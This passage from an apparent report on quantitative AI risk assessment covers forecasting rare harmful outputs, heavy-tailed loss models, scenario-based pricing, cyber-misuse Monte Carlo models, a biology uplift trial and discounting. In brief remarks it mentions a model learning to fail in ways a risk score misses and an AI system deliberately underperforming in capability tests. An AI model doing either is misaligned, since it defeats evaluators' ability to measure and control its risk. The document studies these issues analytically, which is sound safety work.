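Here *k* is the number of answers, and *h* is 1 if a judge model classifies the answer *x<sub>i</sub>* as harmful and 0 otherwise. If half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each harmful answer, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about that size with 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition did.

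Asking a model only once can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its single most likely answer to each. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Wording also affects the risk. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but one of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that chance to 19%. A test set with a single wording of each request could easily miss this.

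The method needs access to the model's internal weights, and its estimates depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the method can't establish a failure rate of one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also tested their forecasts for unseen queries under fairly easy conditions. They split 7,725 rewordings at random, 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment, so nearly every request had versions in both parts.

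*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why Jones and colleagues' forecast fails. The trend may bend beyond the tested range, or the test may lack a rare kind of input. If one query in 10,000 is of a kind that causes failure half the time, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of them, and a line fitted to that sample would then carry no information about them. Ten million uses would include about 1,000 such queries, which would cause about 500 failures.

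Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts that people had sent to chatbots and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. When they used a small sample of prompts to forecast this probability for the worst prompt in a larger set, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose because its error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

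They address this by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During extra training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the worst deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They block adjustments that would reduce the error by making a score riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about eight. In a navigation task with rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did just as well.

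Training a model against a risk score can also make the score less trustworthy, because the model may learn to fail in ways that the score doesn't register. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling longer replies in the password game. One model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies before retraining and in none afterward. That is reassuring, but they trained only fairly small models, and mostly on artificial tasks. Assessors who receive a finished model can't use the remedy. Their best option is probably to list unusual kinds of input and test each one separately.

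All of these forecasts extrapolate to more queries under the same conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical overall and still differ enormously in their extremes. A forecast made before the companies let the assistant change live databases would therefore not cover sessions after that change. These methods also do not estimate the size or timing of losses. A forecast that the assistant will delete five live databases in ten million sessions does not show whether a deletion loses an hour's work or $2bn, or whether the loss occurs this week or in four years.

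### How large the loss is

In channel C, the loss *X* follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100M and a tail index α of 1.5. In millions of dollars,

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{100}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{100\,\alpha}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{median} = 100 \times 2^{1/\alpha}$$

The formula for the mean applies only when α is above 1. The mean loss is $300M and the median is $159M, so a typical incident costs about half the average. An incident has a 3.16% chance of costing more than $1bn. With a 1% chance of an incident each year, the yearly probability of a loss above $1bn is about 1 in 3,160.

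The companies' second release rule requires this probability to be below 1 in 10,000, so the assistant fails it on channel C alone. To pass, the companies would have to reduce the yearly chance of an incident from 1% to less than 0.32%, or show that the tail index is above 2. Showing from experience alone that the yearly chance is that low would take about 950 years without an incident, by the rule of three.

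Small changes in the tail index have large effects. The table keeps the 1% chance of an incident and the $100M minimum.

| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Mean with losses capped at $1bn | Yearly chance of a loss above $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $141M | $200M | $190M | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 | $159M | $300M | $237M | 1 in 3,160 |
| 1.1 | $188M | $1.1bn | $306M | 1 in 1,260 |
| 1 | $200M | Infinite | $330M | 1 in 1,000 |

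The rows have similar medians but very different means, so someone who looked only at typical incidents would struggle to tell them apart. At an index of 1.1, channel C contributes $11M of expected harm instead of $3M. This raises the total for a one-year assessment window from $24.1M to $32.1M, which exceeds the $30M limit in the first release rule.

Capping the loss per event, as some cyber risk models do, hides most of this difference. A $1bn cap removes 21% of the mean at an index of 1.5 and 72% at 1.1. A cap is reasonable if something real limits the loss, such as the total value of the companies' data. If the analyst chose the cap to keep the estimate stable, it removes the losses that the second release rule is about.

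### Why the average of past losses is usually too low

Averaging past incidents usually underestimates the mean loss when losses have a Pareto tail. At an index of 1.5, the worst 1% of incidents each cost more than $2.15 billion and together account for 22% of the mean. A sample of ten incidents has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and such samples average $238 million. The other 10% of samples average about $890 million. Over all possible samples, the method gives the correct mean of $300 million, but most assessors would underestimate it and a few would overestimate it badly.

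Instead of averaging, statisticians often fit a curve to the largest losses only. They choose a threshold *u*, keep the losses above it, and record by how much each one exceeds it. For a wide range of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, these excesses *y* approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

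The scale σ describes the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ describes how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ, so channel C has a shape of 0.67. A shape of zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative shape means losses have a maximum. The analyst estimates σ and ξ from the excesses, then multiplies the formula by the fraction of losses above *u* to get the probability of losses larger than any on record. Raising the threshold keeps ordinary losses from distorting the fit, but it can leave very few losses to fit.

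Even the right curve can't make up for missing data. Suppose the assessors know that losses follow a Pareto distribution with a $100 million minimum, and their best estimate of the tail index is 1.5.

| Incidents observed | 95% interval for the tail index | Mean loss | Yearly chance of a loss above $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 to 2.56 | $164M to infinite | 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 520 |
| 100 | 1.22 to 1.81 | $224M to $554M | 1 in 6,400 to 1 in 1,700 |

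With ten incidents, the assessors couldn't tell whether the assistant meets the second release rule. With 100, they could be fairly confident that it doesn't meet the rule, although the mean would still be uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. But 100 incidents would mean at least $10bn of losses, and any sensible company would have withdrawn the assistant long before then. So the assessors have to use a tail index from other software failures and argue that the assistant's failures would be similar.

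### Should an infinite average decide anything?

A tail index of 1 or below makes the mean infinite. The average of past losses never converges, because eventually a new loss is large enough to raise it again.

Ignorance can produce such a tail even when the losses themselves are well behaved. Suppose an assessor knows that losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, but has no idea of their average size and treats every order of magnitude as equally plausible. After *n* losses with a total of *T*, the probability that the next one exceeds *x* is

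$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{T}{T + x}\right)^{n}$$

The assessor's distribution for the next loss is a generalized Pareto distribution with a tail index of *n*, the number of losses observed so far. After one observed loss the index is 1, so the expected next loss is infinite, even though every exponential distribution has a finite mean.

Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", from the economics of climate change, combines this kind of uncertainty with the assumption that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach ruin. The expected cost of a possible catastrophe can then be infinite. If it is, under ordinary cost-benefit analysis it is worth paying almost anything to make the catastrophe slightly less likely.

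A ceiling on real losses would make the mean finite, but expected harm would still depend heavily on the tail index, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. If channel C had a tail index of 1 and no loss could exceed $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output, the mean loss would be $1.5bn and the expected harm $15M a year. With an index of 0.7, which ten incidents could barely rule out, the same ceiling gives an expected harm of $208M a year.

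People probably don't treat ruin as infinitely bad either, since they accept small risks of death for modest benefits, as when they drive across town to a cheaper shop. And if refusing to release an AI system also carries a tiny risk of catastrophe, perhaps because it delays a medical discovery, both options have an infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't be used to rank them.

These objections seem strong enough to reject the argument that an infinite mean loss justifies unlimited spending. They don't justify ignoring the tail, because the chance of a loss above $1bn is finite at every tail index and it still makes sense to limit it. For channel C, that chance is too high at any tail index below 2, whether or not the mean is finite.

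### Pricing disasters that have not happened

When there are no past incidents from which to estimate losses, assessors can use invented scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a process with two separate groups. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what, in which order, and where a different action would have prevented it. A group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost on average. An agency multiplies the two figures, adds the result to those for other scenarios, publishes everything and commissions the next story.

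Writing scenarios is meant to help analysts think of events before they happen. People tend to treat the worst event on record as the worst possible, a habit that Carpenter and colleagues, following the writer Nassim Taleb, call the Lucretius problem. In their model, an analyst who doesn't write scenarios still has a probability π of thinking of each risk. If underwriters put the event's yearly frequency at λ and its mean loss at μ, the analyst underestimates the expected yearly loss by an average of (1 − π)λμ. For a $4 billion event with a yearly chance of 0.2% and a π of 25%, the average shortfall is $6 million out of an expected yearly loss of $8 million.

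That shortfall is relative to the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which is optimistic for events nobody has seen, because the underwriters may all make the same mistake. Keeping the groups apart should help with one kind of error, since a person who has just written a vivid disaster may find it too believable. Carpenter and colleagues present a mathematical model and an institutional design, but no test of whether the resulting estimates are accurate.

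The model also assumes that the mean loss is finite, which excludes the case the dismal theorem is about. It leaves out slowly changing risks by design, so it suits channel C much better than the gradual loss of reviewing skill.

Part of this process already exists for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes an annual exercise in which the US Treasury sends insurers a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. It includes precise coordinates for the crash and assumptions about how quickly cloud service returns. All but the smallest insurers have been required to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant ones respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants,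 losses exceeded $240bn.

The essay proposes a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks. The terrorism programme costs only $4M to $7M a year, and insurers already employ people who can estimate losses. Better data would also be useful. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, recommends a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack the frequency and severity figures they need to set prices.

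The Treasury's scenarios are mostly local, while an AI disaster could be global and set off further disasters. Carpenter and his co-authors accept that this is a real concern, but reply that the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack would resemble damage that insurers already estimate, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in late 2001. The first reply is more convincing for damaged buildings and interrupted business than for a failure with no close precedent.

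Another limitation of the terrorism exercise is that insurers estimate how much an attack would cost them, but not how likely it is. The exercise also leaves out uninsured losses. An AI version would need probability estimates too, and those are harder to check.

For channel C, the results might look like this, with invented scenarios and estimates.

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss per year |
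|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant deletes one company's customer records and their backups | 0.6% | $150M | $0.9M |
| It corrupts payment data at several companies before anyone notices | 0.15% | $600M | $0.9M |
| It sends a faulty update to every customer's machines | 0.02% | $3bn | $0.6M |

The total is $2.4M a year, close to the $3M from the Pareto calculation, and scenarios that nobody wrote could easily account for the difference. The chance of a loss above $1bn is 1 in 5,000, so the assistant fails the second release rule again. This result depends entirely on the 0.02% in the last row. An underwriter who thought 0.005% more plausible would put the chance at 1 in 20,000 and pass the assistant, and no incident on record could show which estimate was right.

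## Choosing between a single number and a full distribution

Suppose an underwriter thinks the yearly chance of the $3bn faulty update is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.005%. The average is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000, and at that probability the assistant fails the second release rule. The underwriter could report the average as a point estimate, which is a single number given for an uncertain quantity, such as its mean, median or most likely value. Or the underwriter could report both figures and let the assessors work out an outcome distribution for each, which gives every possible amount of harm and its probability.

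### When one number is enough

Estimating a distribution takes time, and sometimes it doesn't change the decision. If the immediate damage in channel A could be anything from $8M to $12M instead of exactly $10M, the total for a one-year window would be between $22.1M and $26.1M. That whole range is below the $30M limit on expected harm, so the assessors can use $10M and spend their time on something else.

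A mean is also enough if the decision depends only on expected harm and the calculation only involves addition. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whatever the shapes of the distributions and even if the parts are correlated. Medians don't have this property. Channel C causes no loss in 99 years out of 100, so its median annual loss is zero, and adding up medians would omit the large incident from the total.

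One number can also describe the total of many small, independent losses. If a company has about 10,000 small outages a year at an average of $1,000 each, the total will usually be within about 3% of $10M. But averaging only removes chance variation. If the assessors don't know whether the average outage costs $500 or $2,000, the large number of outages doesn't make them any surer of next year's total.

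### Multiplying uncertain factors

Most models of AI risk multiply several uncertain numbers, and best guesses go wrong when multiplied. Suppose the assessors estimate the cost of channel B, the security flaws, from scratch. They guess 1,000 programs with 2 serious flaws each, 0.05 break-ins per flaw, 400 stolen records per break-in and a cost of $100 per record. The product of these guesses is $4M.

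Each guess is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. Suppose each factor is also lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a log standard deviation of 1. In plain terms, the assessors are 90% sure that each guess is within a factor of about five of the truth. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times *e* raised to half the log variance. If the factors are independent, their log variances add up to 5, so for the product

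$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{5/2} \approx 12.2$$

The median of the product is $4M, but the mean is $48.7M. The true figure exceeds this mean only about 13% of the time, and much of the expected harm comes from cases where several guesses were too low at once. Adding channels A and C and counting harm without a time limit brings the total to $17M with the median for channel B, or $61.7M with the mean. The first release rule limits expected harm, so the $61.7M total applies and the assistant fails.

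Multiplying the five means, each about 1.65 times its median, gives the correct $48.7M. This works only if the factors are independent. Better tools for attackers, for example, could raise both the number of break-ins per flaw and the number of records per break-in. The table shows the effect of an equal correlation between the logarithms of every pair of factors.

| Correlation | Median of the product | Mean of the product |
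|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | $4M | $17.9M |
| 0 | $4M | $48.7M |
| 0.1 | $4M | $132M |
| 0.2 | $4M | $360M |

If the correlation between the factors is only 0.2, multiplying their means gives an estimate about seven times too low. Assessors rarely have enough data to measure correlations this small, but they can at least ask what might raise several factors at once.

### When uncertainty lowers the estimate

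Uncertainty doesn't always make the estimate worse. Consider a disaster with a 1% chance of happening in each year that it has not yet happened. Over 50 years, the chance that it happens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{50} = 39.5\%$$

Now suppose the yearly chance is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal odds. The average is still 1%, but the 50-year probability is 4.9% at the lower rate and 61.7% at the higher one, which average to 33.3%. The higher rate adds less than one might expect because only the first disaster counts, and at that rate it will probably happen before the 50 years are over.

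Uncertainty about the input lowers the average result if the result rises more and more slowly as the input grows, and raises it if the result rises faster and faster. This is Jensen's inequality.

How much the choice matters depends on what the assessors want to know. A point estimate is enough for the chance of disaster over one year, since both versions give exactly 1%. It is also enough for the expected number of disasters in 50 years if the disaster can recur, since both give 0.5. But it misleads assessors who want the chance of at least one disaster over a long window.

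### From experts' ranges to yearly damage

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, published a method that carries uncertainty through a chain of factors. It splits attack scenarios into factors, estimates each one without AI and then with it, and combines the estimates by simulation.

The categories of attacker, target and attack allow 560 combinations, so the modellers keep a few that are plausible and mostly have precedents. They accept that this favours familiar attacks over new ones. Smaller factors are easier to estimate, but experts may imagine different attacks when estimating them, so the combined numbers may not describe any real attack.

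Every estimate comes with a range. For one ransomware scenario without AI, the modellers put the attacker's chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines at 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%. To estimate AI's effect, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the true value. They repeat this for about five levels of AI capability, discuss their answers and revise them.

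To check the estimates made without AI, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert for review. In all three comments, the expert pointed back towards the original figures. For example, the team had changed one probability from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. This is mildly reassuring, but the expert knew that some values might be false, and a reviewer without that warning might have read less carefully.

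Murray and colleagues model probabilities with the Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. An expert's best guess is usually the peak of the distribution, and the mean can be well above it. For instance, Beta(2, 8) peaks at 12.5% but has a mean of 20%. If an attack needs three such steps, multiplying the peaks gives 0.2%, while multiplying the means gives 0.8%.

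For quantities such as the damage per attack, they use the PERT distribution, a stretched Beta with a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

With a minimum of $0.5M, a most likely value of $1M and a maximum of $19.5M, the mean is $4M. This distribution has zero probability above its maximum, so it can't have a heavy tail like channel C's.

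Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculates the yearly damage. Each expert's answers are kept together because mixing them can change the mean. For example, if one expert expects 10 successful attacks a year at $1M each and another expects 100 at $10M each, their totals are $10M and $1bn, with a mean of $505M. If the simulation mixed their answers freely, half the runs would give $100M and the mean would fall to $302.5M.

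Murray and colleagues link the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events depend on which. If an attack needs two steps to succeed, the network multiplies their probabilities. If either of two independent routes is enough, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>), where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that each route succeeds. They kept the network static for practical reasons, because they had little data.

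Some simplifications in these risk models probably make the risk look smaller. The models assign zero probability to routes that nobody has modelled. They also don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose there are equal odds of 10 attackers who each succeed 1% of the time and 30 who each succeed 3% of the time. The expected number of successes is 0.5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 0.4. And if testers have underestimated what an AI system can do, perhaps because it deliberately performed badly, every risk model based on those tests will underestimate the risk.

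An expert who estimates that the *average* damage from an attack is between $1M and $5M may still expect a few attacks to cost $100M. The simulated spread reflects only uncertainty about that average.

### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of the nine, the estimated total risk was higher when attackers used the best AI systems available at the time than when they used little or no AI. It was significantly higher still when they used a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks.

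AI raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Their shares of the increase varied between scenarios, and no single factor was mainly responsible. AI didn't consistently favour beginners or experts. It helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage, which are three of the 14 attack stages in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Its effect varied a lot within each stage.

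Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine risk models. For the other eight, the team used language models that played different kinds of security expert, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. The language models' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but they often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimate of total risk was lower. The language models also gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI.

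A narrow range can be a sign of overconfidence. Answers from one language model may share the same mistakes, even if the model answers as a different invented expert each time. The human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. They therefore disagreed most about the most capable systems, which a developer would most want to assess.

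The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, which seems right. The comparisons between attack stages are probably more useful than the dollar totals, because a defender can use them to decide where to look first even if every total is off by the same factor.

### Separating ignorance from chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty is the variation that would remain with full knowledge. For channel C, uncertainty about the yearly chance of an incident is epistemic, while uncertainty about whether an incident happens next year, given that chance, is aleatory.

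Suppose the assessors think the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, and they know that losses follow a Pareto distribution with a mean of $300M.

| Yearly chance of an incident | Expected loss per year | Yearly chance of a loss above $1bn | Meets the second release rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.6M | 1 in 15,800 | Yes |
| 1.8% | $5.4M | 1 in 1,760 | No |
| Average of the two | $3M | 1 in 3,160 | No |

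A simulation that varies only the unknown yearly chance of an incident, as Murray and colleagues' method would, produces expected losses of $0.6M and $5.4M. No year costs either amount, because a year has either no incident or one that costs at least $100M. A reader might therefore mistake $5.4M for the cost of the worst possible year.

Two-level Monte Carlo sampling keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

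1. In the outer loop, draw one possible value for each thing the assessors don't know, here the yearly chance.
2. In the inner loop, hold that value fixed, simulate many years and draw an exceedance curve from the losses.
3. Return to the outer loop, draw again and repeat.

The shape of each curve shows the effect of chance, and the gaps between curves show the effect of ignorance. Together, the curves are a simulated version of Kaplan and Garrick's family of risk curves. Murray and colleagues left this technique out to keep their first version simple, but they list it as a possible extension.

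It is useful to separate uncertainty about the yearly chance of an incident from luck in whether one happens, because they call for different responses. Better incident records could show which yearly chance is right, but they wouldn't make next year's luck any more predictable. To limit the effect of bad luck, the companies could buy insurance, keep separate backups or give the assistant access to fewer systems.

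It also shows that the second release rule doesn't specify how sure the assessors must be that the chance of a loss above $1bn is low enough. The assistant passes if the rule requires 50% confidence but fails if it requires 95%. It also fails if the assessors use the average chance, which is the natural figure if the companies must decide now and can't learn more.

A nested simulation can take a lot of computing time. An event with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year appears about 100 times in a million simulated years, so 1,000 outer draws with a million years each would mean simulating a billion years. For channel C, the assessors can replace the inner loop with the Pareto formula, but a complicated network may have no equivalent formula.

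### A low median and a much higher mean

A 2022 dispute shows how much an assessor's choice of average can matter. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, had offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which six things must all happen before AI permanently disempowers humanity. For example, aligning AI with human aims must turn out to be hard, and people must fail to stop a misaligned system from gaining power.

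Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to give a probability for each of six steps. A program then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

When every step in a chain must happen, one low probability makes the whole product low, and a high probability at another step can't make up for it. Six steps at 60% each have a product of about 5%. Changing one of them to 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 8%.

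But the 1.6% was a geometric mean of the odds, an average that gives very low values a lot of influence. The simple mean of the same results was about 9.6%. One reader pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated results were above 35%. Even if every other result had been zero, the overall probability would have been at least 2.7%, so it couldn't be 1.6%.

The reader's argument seems decisive for anyone who needs one probability. If a disaster's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, its overall chance is 25%, and a fair insurance premium would reflect that. A low median means that the risk is probably small, but the mean determines the expected harm.

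Bates's better argument was for looking at the whole distribution. In the comments, Bates compared the problem to a house that has either a 1% or a 50% yearly chance of fire, depending on which electrician wired it. An owner who knows only the average might buy expensive insurance, but it would be much better to find out who did the wiring and replace it only if the risk is 50%.

Mixing different respondents' answers also lowered the result. Another reader imagined one person who gives 10% at all six steps and one who gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. If a program picks each step's answer at random from the two people, the mean falls to about 2.6%. When Bates recalculated the survey using each respondent's own six answers, the simple mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing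 from one expert at a time.

The survey was small, its participants chose to take part, and the answers are four years old, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. But the same answers produced 1.6%, 9.6% or 17.3% depending on how the analyst combined them, so a reader who sees only one such number needs to know which method was used.

### A trial that found "no significant difference"

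Experts' guesses about how much AI helps people are a weak input to any risk model, and a randomised trial can replace some of them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 without the usual safety classifiers. Participants attempted tasks representing steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

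The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and a headline writer could easily summarize that as "AI doesn't help novices".

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 of 1,000 novices succeeded at the same tasks without AI, that interval would correspond to between about 16 and 172 successes per 1,000 with it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the estimate from 0.79 to 1.18.

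Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Because it would probably have missed an effect of that size, its result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

After seeing the results, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. For a "typical" task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

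The same trial therefore gives point estimates on both sides of 1. The pooled estimate uses more of the data, including the cell culture task, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis afterwards, and its result depends on how the statistical model shares information between tasks.

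A risk modeller should use the whole interval. Using "no significant difference" would set the multiplier to exactly 1, with no uncertainty. Using 1.42 alone would leave out both the chance that AI made no difference and the chance that it more than doubled success. Given the interval, a very large average effect is unlikely for these novices and these models. The interval is much weaker evidence about skilled users or newer systems, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

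### Which summary suits which decision

Even an assessor with a full distribution usually has to summarise it. For channel C, which has a 1% yearly chance of an incident and a tail index of 1.5, different summaries lead to very different answers.

| Summary | Value for one year | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $3M | Comparing a safeguard's cost with the average harm it prevents |
| Median | $0 | Planning for a typical year |
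| 99.9% quantile | $464M | Setting aside enough money for all but one year in 1,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | $1.39bn | Checking whether a company could survive a very bad year |
| Exceedance curve | 1 in 3,160 for a loss above $1bn, with a probability for every other amount | Checking limits on severe losses |

The median is useless for a rare disaster, since it would be zero even if an incident cost a trillion dollars. It is more helpful for harms that occur every year, such as outages, where a few bad years could raise the mean above a typical year's losses.

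A quantile is the loss that a given share of years do not exceed, and it doesn't reflect how large losses are in the remaining years. Channel C's 99% quantile is $0 because exactly 99% of years have no incident. The quantile for two groups combined can also exceed the sum of their separate quantiles. If two groups of companies each face channel C independently, each has a 99% quantile of $0, but their combined 99% quantile is $159M. A regulator who checked the groups separately would see no loss at that level.

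Expected shortfall, the average loss across a chosen percentage of the worst cases, avoids both problems. For the worst 1% of years it is $300M, the average cost of an incident. But it depends on the far end of the tail, where data are scarcest, and it is infinite if the tail index is 1 or below. A quantile is finite at any tail index, so it may be the only usable number when the tail is very uncertain.

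The choice can reverse a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $2M a year and halves the chance of an incident. It prevents $1.5M of expected harm a year, so the mean alone wouldn't justify buying it. But it also halves the chance of a loss above $1bn, to 1 in 6,320, and a company that would be bankrupted by such a loss might pay the extra $500,000. Even with the safeguard, the assistant would fail the second release rule, which the assessors can check on the exceedance curve but not from the mean.

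An exceedance curve for the total loss contains the other four summaries, so it is the safest one to keep on file. However, it doesn't show when the losses occur. Channel B's eventual $50M looks the same on the curve whether victims pay it next month or over the next 20 years.

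## Giving weight to harms that fall years ahead

A loss in 20 years may deserve less weight than the same loss next month, but assessors often confuse this kind of discounting with cut-off dates and special rules for irreversible harm. Discounting lowers a harm's weight a little for each year of delay, but the weight never reaches zero. A cut-off date gives harms full weight until that date and none afterwards. A special rule for irreversible harm depends on whether anyone can undo the damage, regardless of when it happens.

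If an attacker publishes a hospital's patient records in year six, an assessment with a five-year cut-off excludes the harm, while one with a 3% annual discount rate counts it at 84% of its full weight. Neither method accounts for the fact that nobody can make the records private again.

To discount, an assessor converts each year's expected harm *H<sub>t</sub>* into a present value and adds up the results:

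$$PV = \sum_t \frac{H_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later costs lose weight. At 3%, a $100M loss in 20 years has a present value of $55M. The rates below are "real", meaning they exclude inflation, so the harms must be measured in today's prices.

### Reasons to discount

The UK Treasury commissioned an independent review of its discount rate, which Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, completed in June. Their starting point is the Ramsey rule, to which they add a term for rare disasters:

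$$r = \delta + \mu g + R$$

The term *μg* reflects the expectation that future people will be richer. Freeman and Groom assume that consumption per person grows by *g* = 1.5% a year, so it roughly doubles in 50 years. They set *μ*, which describes how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer, at 1.25. Someone with twice the income then gets about 42% as much benefit from an extra pound. The same logic applies to richer and poorer people alive today, and Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to use the same *μ* for comparing them as for comparing present and future people.

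*R* is −0.5%, because a severe economic collapse would make future people poorer and their losses more serious. With 0.5% for *δ*, explained below, the formula gives 1.875%. Freeman and Groom round this to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. They then add 1 percentage point, for a total of 3%, because the benefits of most public projects rise and fall with the economy, which makes those benefits less valuable.

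Another reason to discount is that a future effect may never occur. The previous UK rate included 1% for catastrophes and other unpredictable risks. Freeman and Groom object that this allowance combines very different events, including the end of society, a collapse in consumption and the failure of a single project.

Putting such chances into the harm estimate is usually clearer. If each year attackers use a quarter of the remaining flaws and companies retire 5% of the affected programs, attackers will eventually use about 83% of the flaws. Channel B's $50M covers only flaws that cause harm, so raising the discount rate to allow for retired programs would count the same effect twice.

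Money can also earn a return, so at a real return of 2%, a company that invests about $34M today can pay $50M of compensation in 20 years. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* describes rates based on market returns as the main alternative to rates based on how society values the future. The argument for using market returns works for repair bills, but it is weaker for injuries that money can't put right, and it assumes that somebody sets the money aside.

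### Where lives are at stake

The remaining term, *δ*, is pure time preference. It gives later well-being less weight simply because it is later, even if the people affected are no richer and the effect is certain. At the UK's rate of 0.5% a year, one death today counts as much as about 12 deaths 500 years from now.

The obvious objection to pure time preference, which gives harms less weight just because they come later, is that the date of a death doesn't make it any less bad for the person who dies. Defenders can point out that people are impatient. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Matthew Taylor gives the example of putting off a trip to the dentist. But that is a choice about one's own discomfort, so it is weak evidence for how to weigh harm to strangers. Taylor's colleague Hayden Holmes adds that many people would accept slightly worse health now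 in return for better health later in life.

A stronger defence of giving later harms less weight is that if all generations count equally and there may be very many of them, people today might have to make enormous sacrifices for small improvements later. That is a real problem, but it seems better to limit the sacrifices directly than to treat later deaths as less serious.

Freeman and Groom keep the 0.5%, based on expert opinion and rather thin evidence. They also recommend reporting undiscounted effects over time for projects that affect several generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately. An assessor can do the same with AI harms by listing each year's deaths and injuries next to the discounted dollar total.

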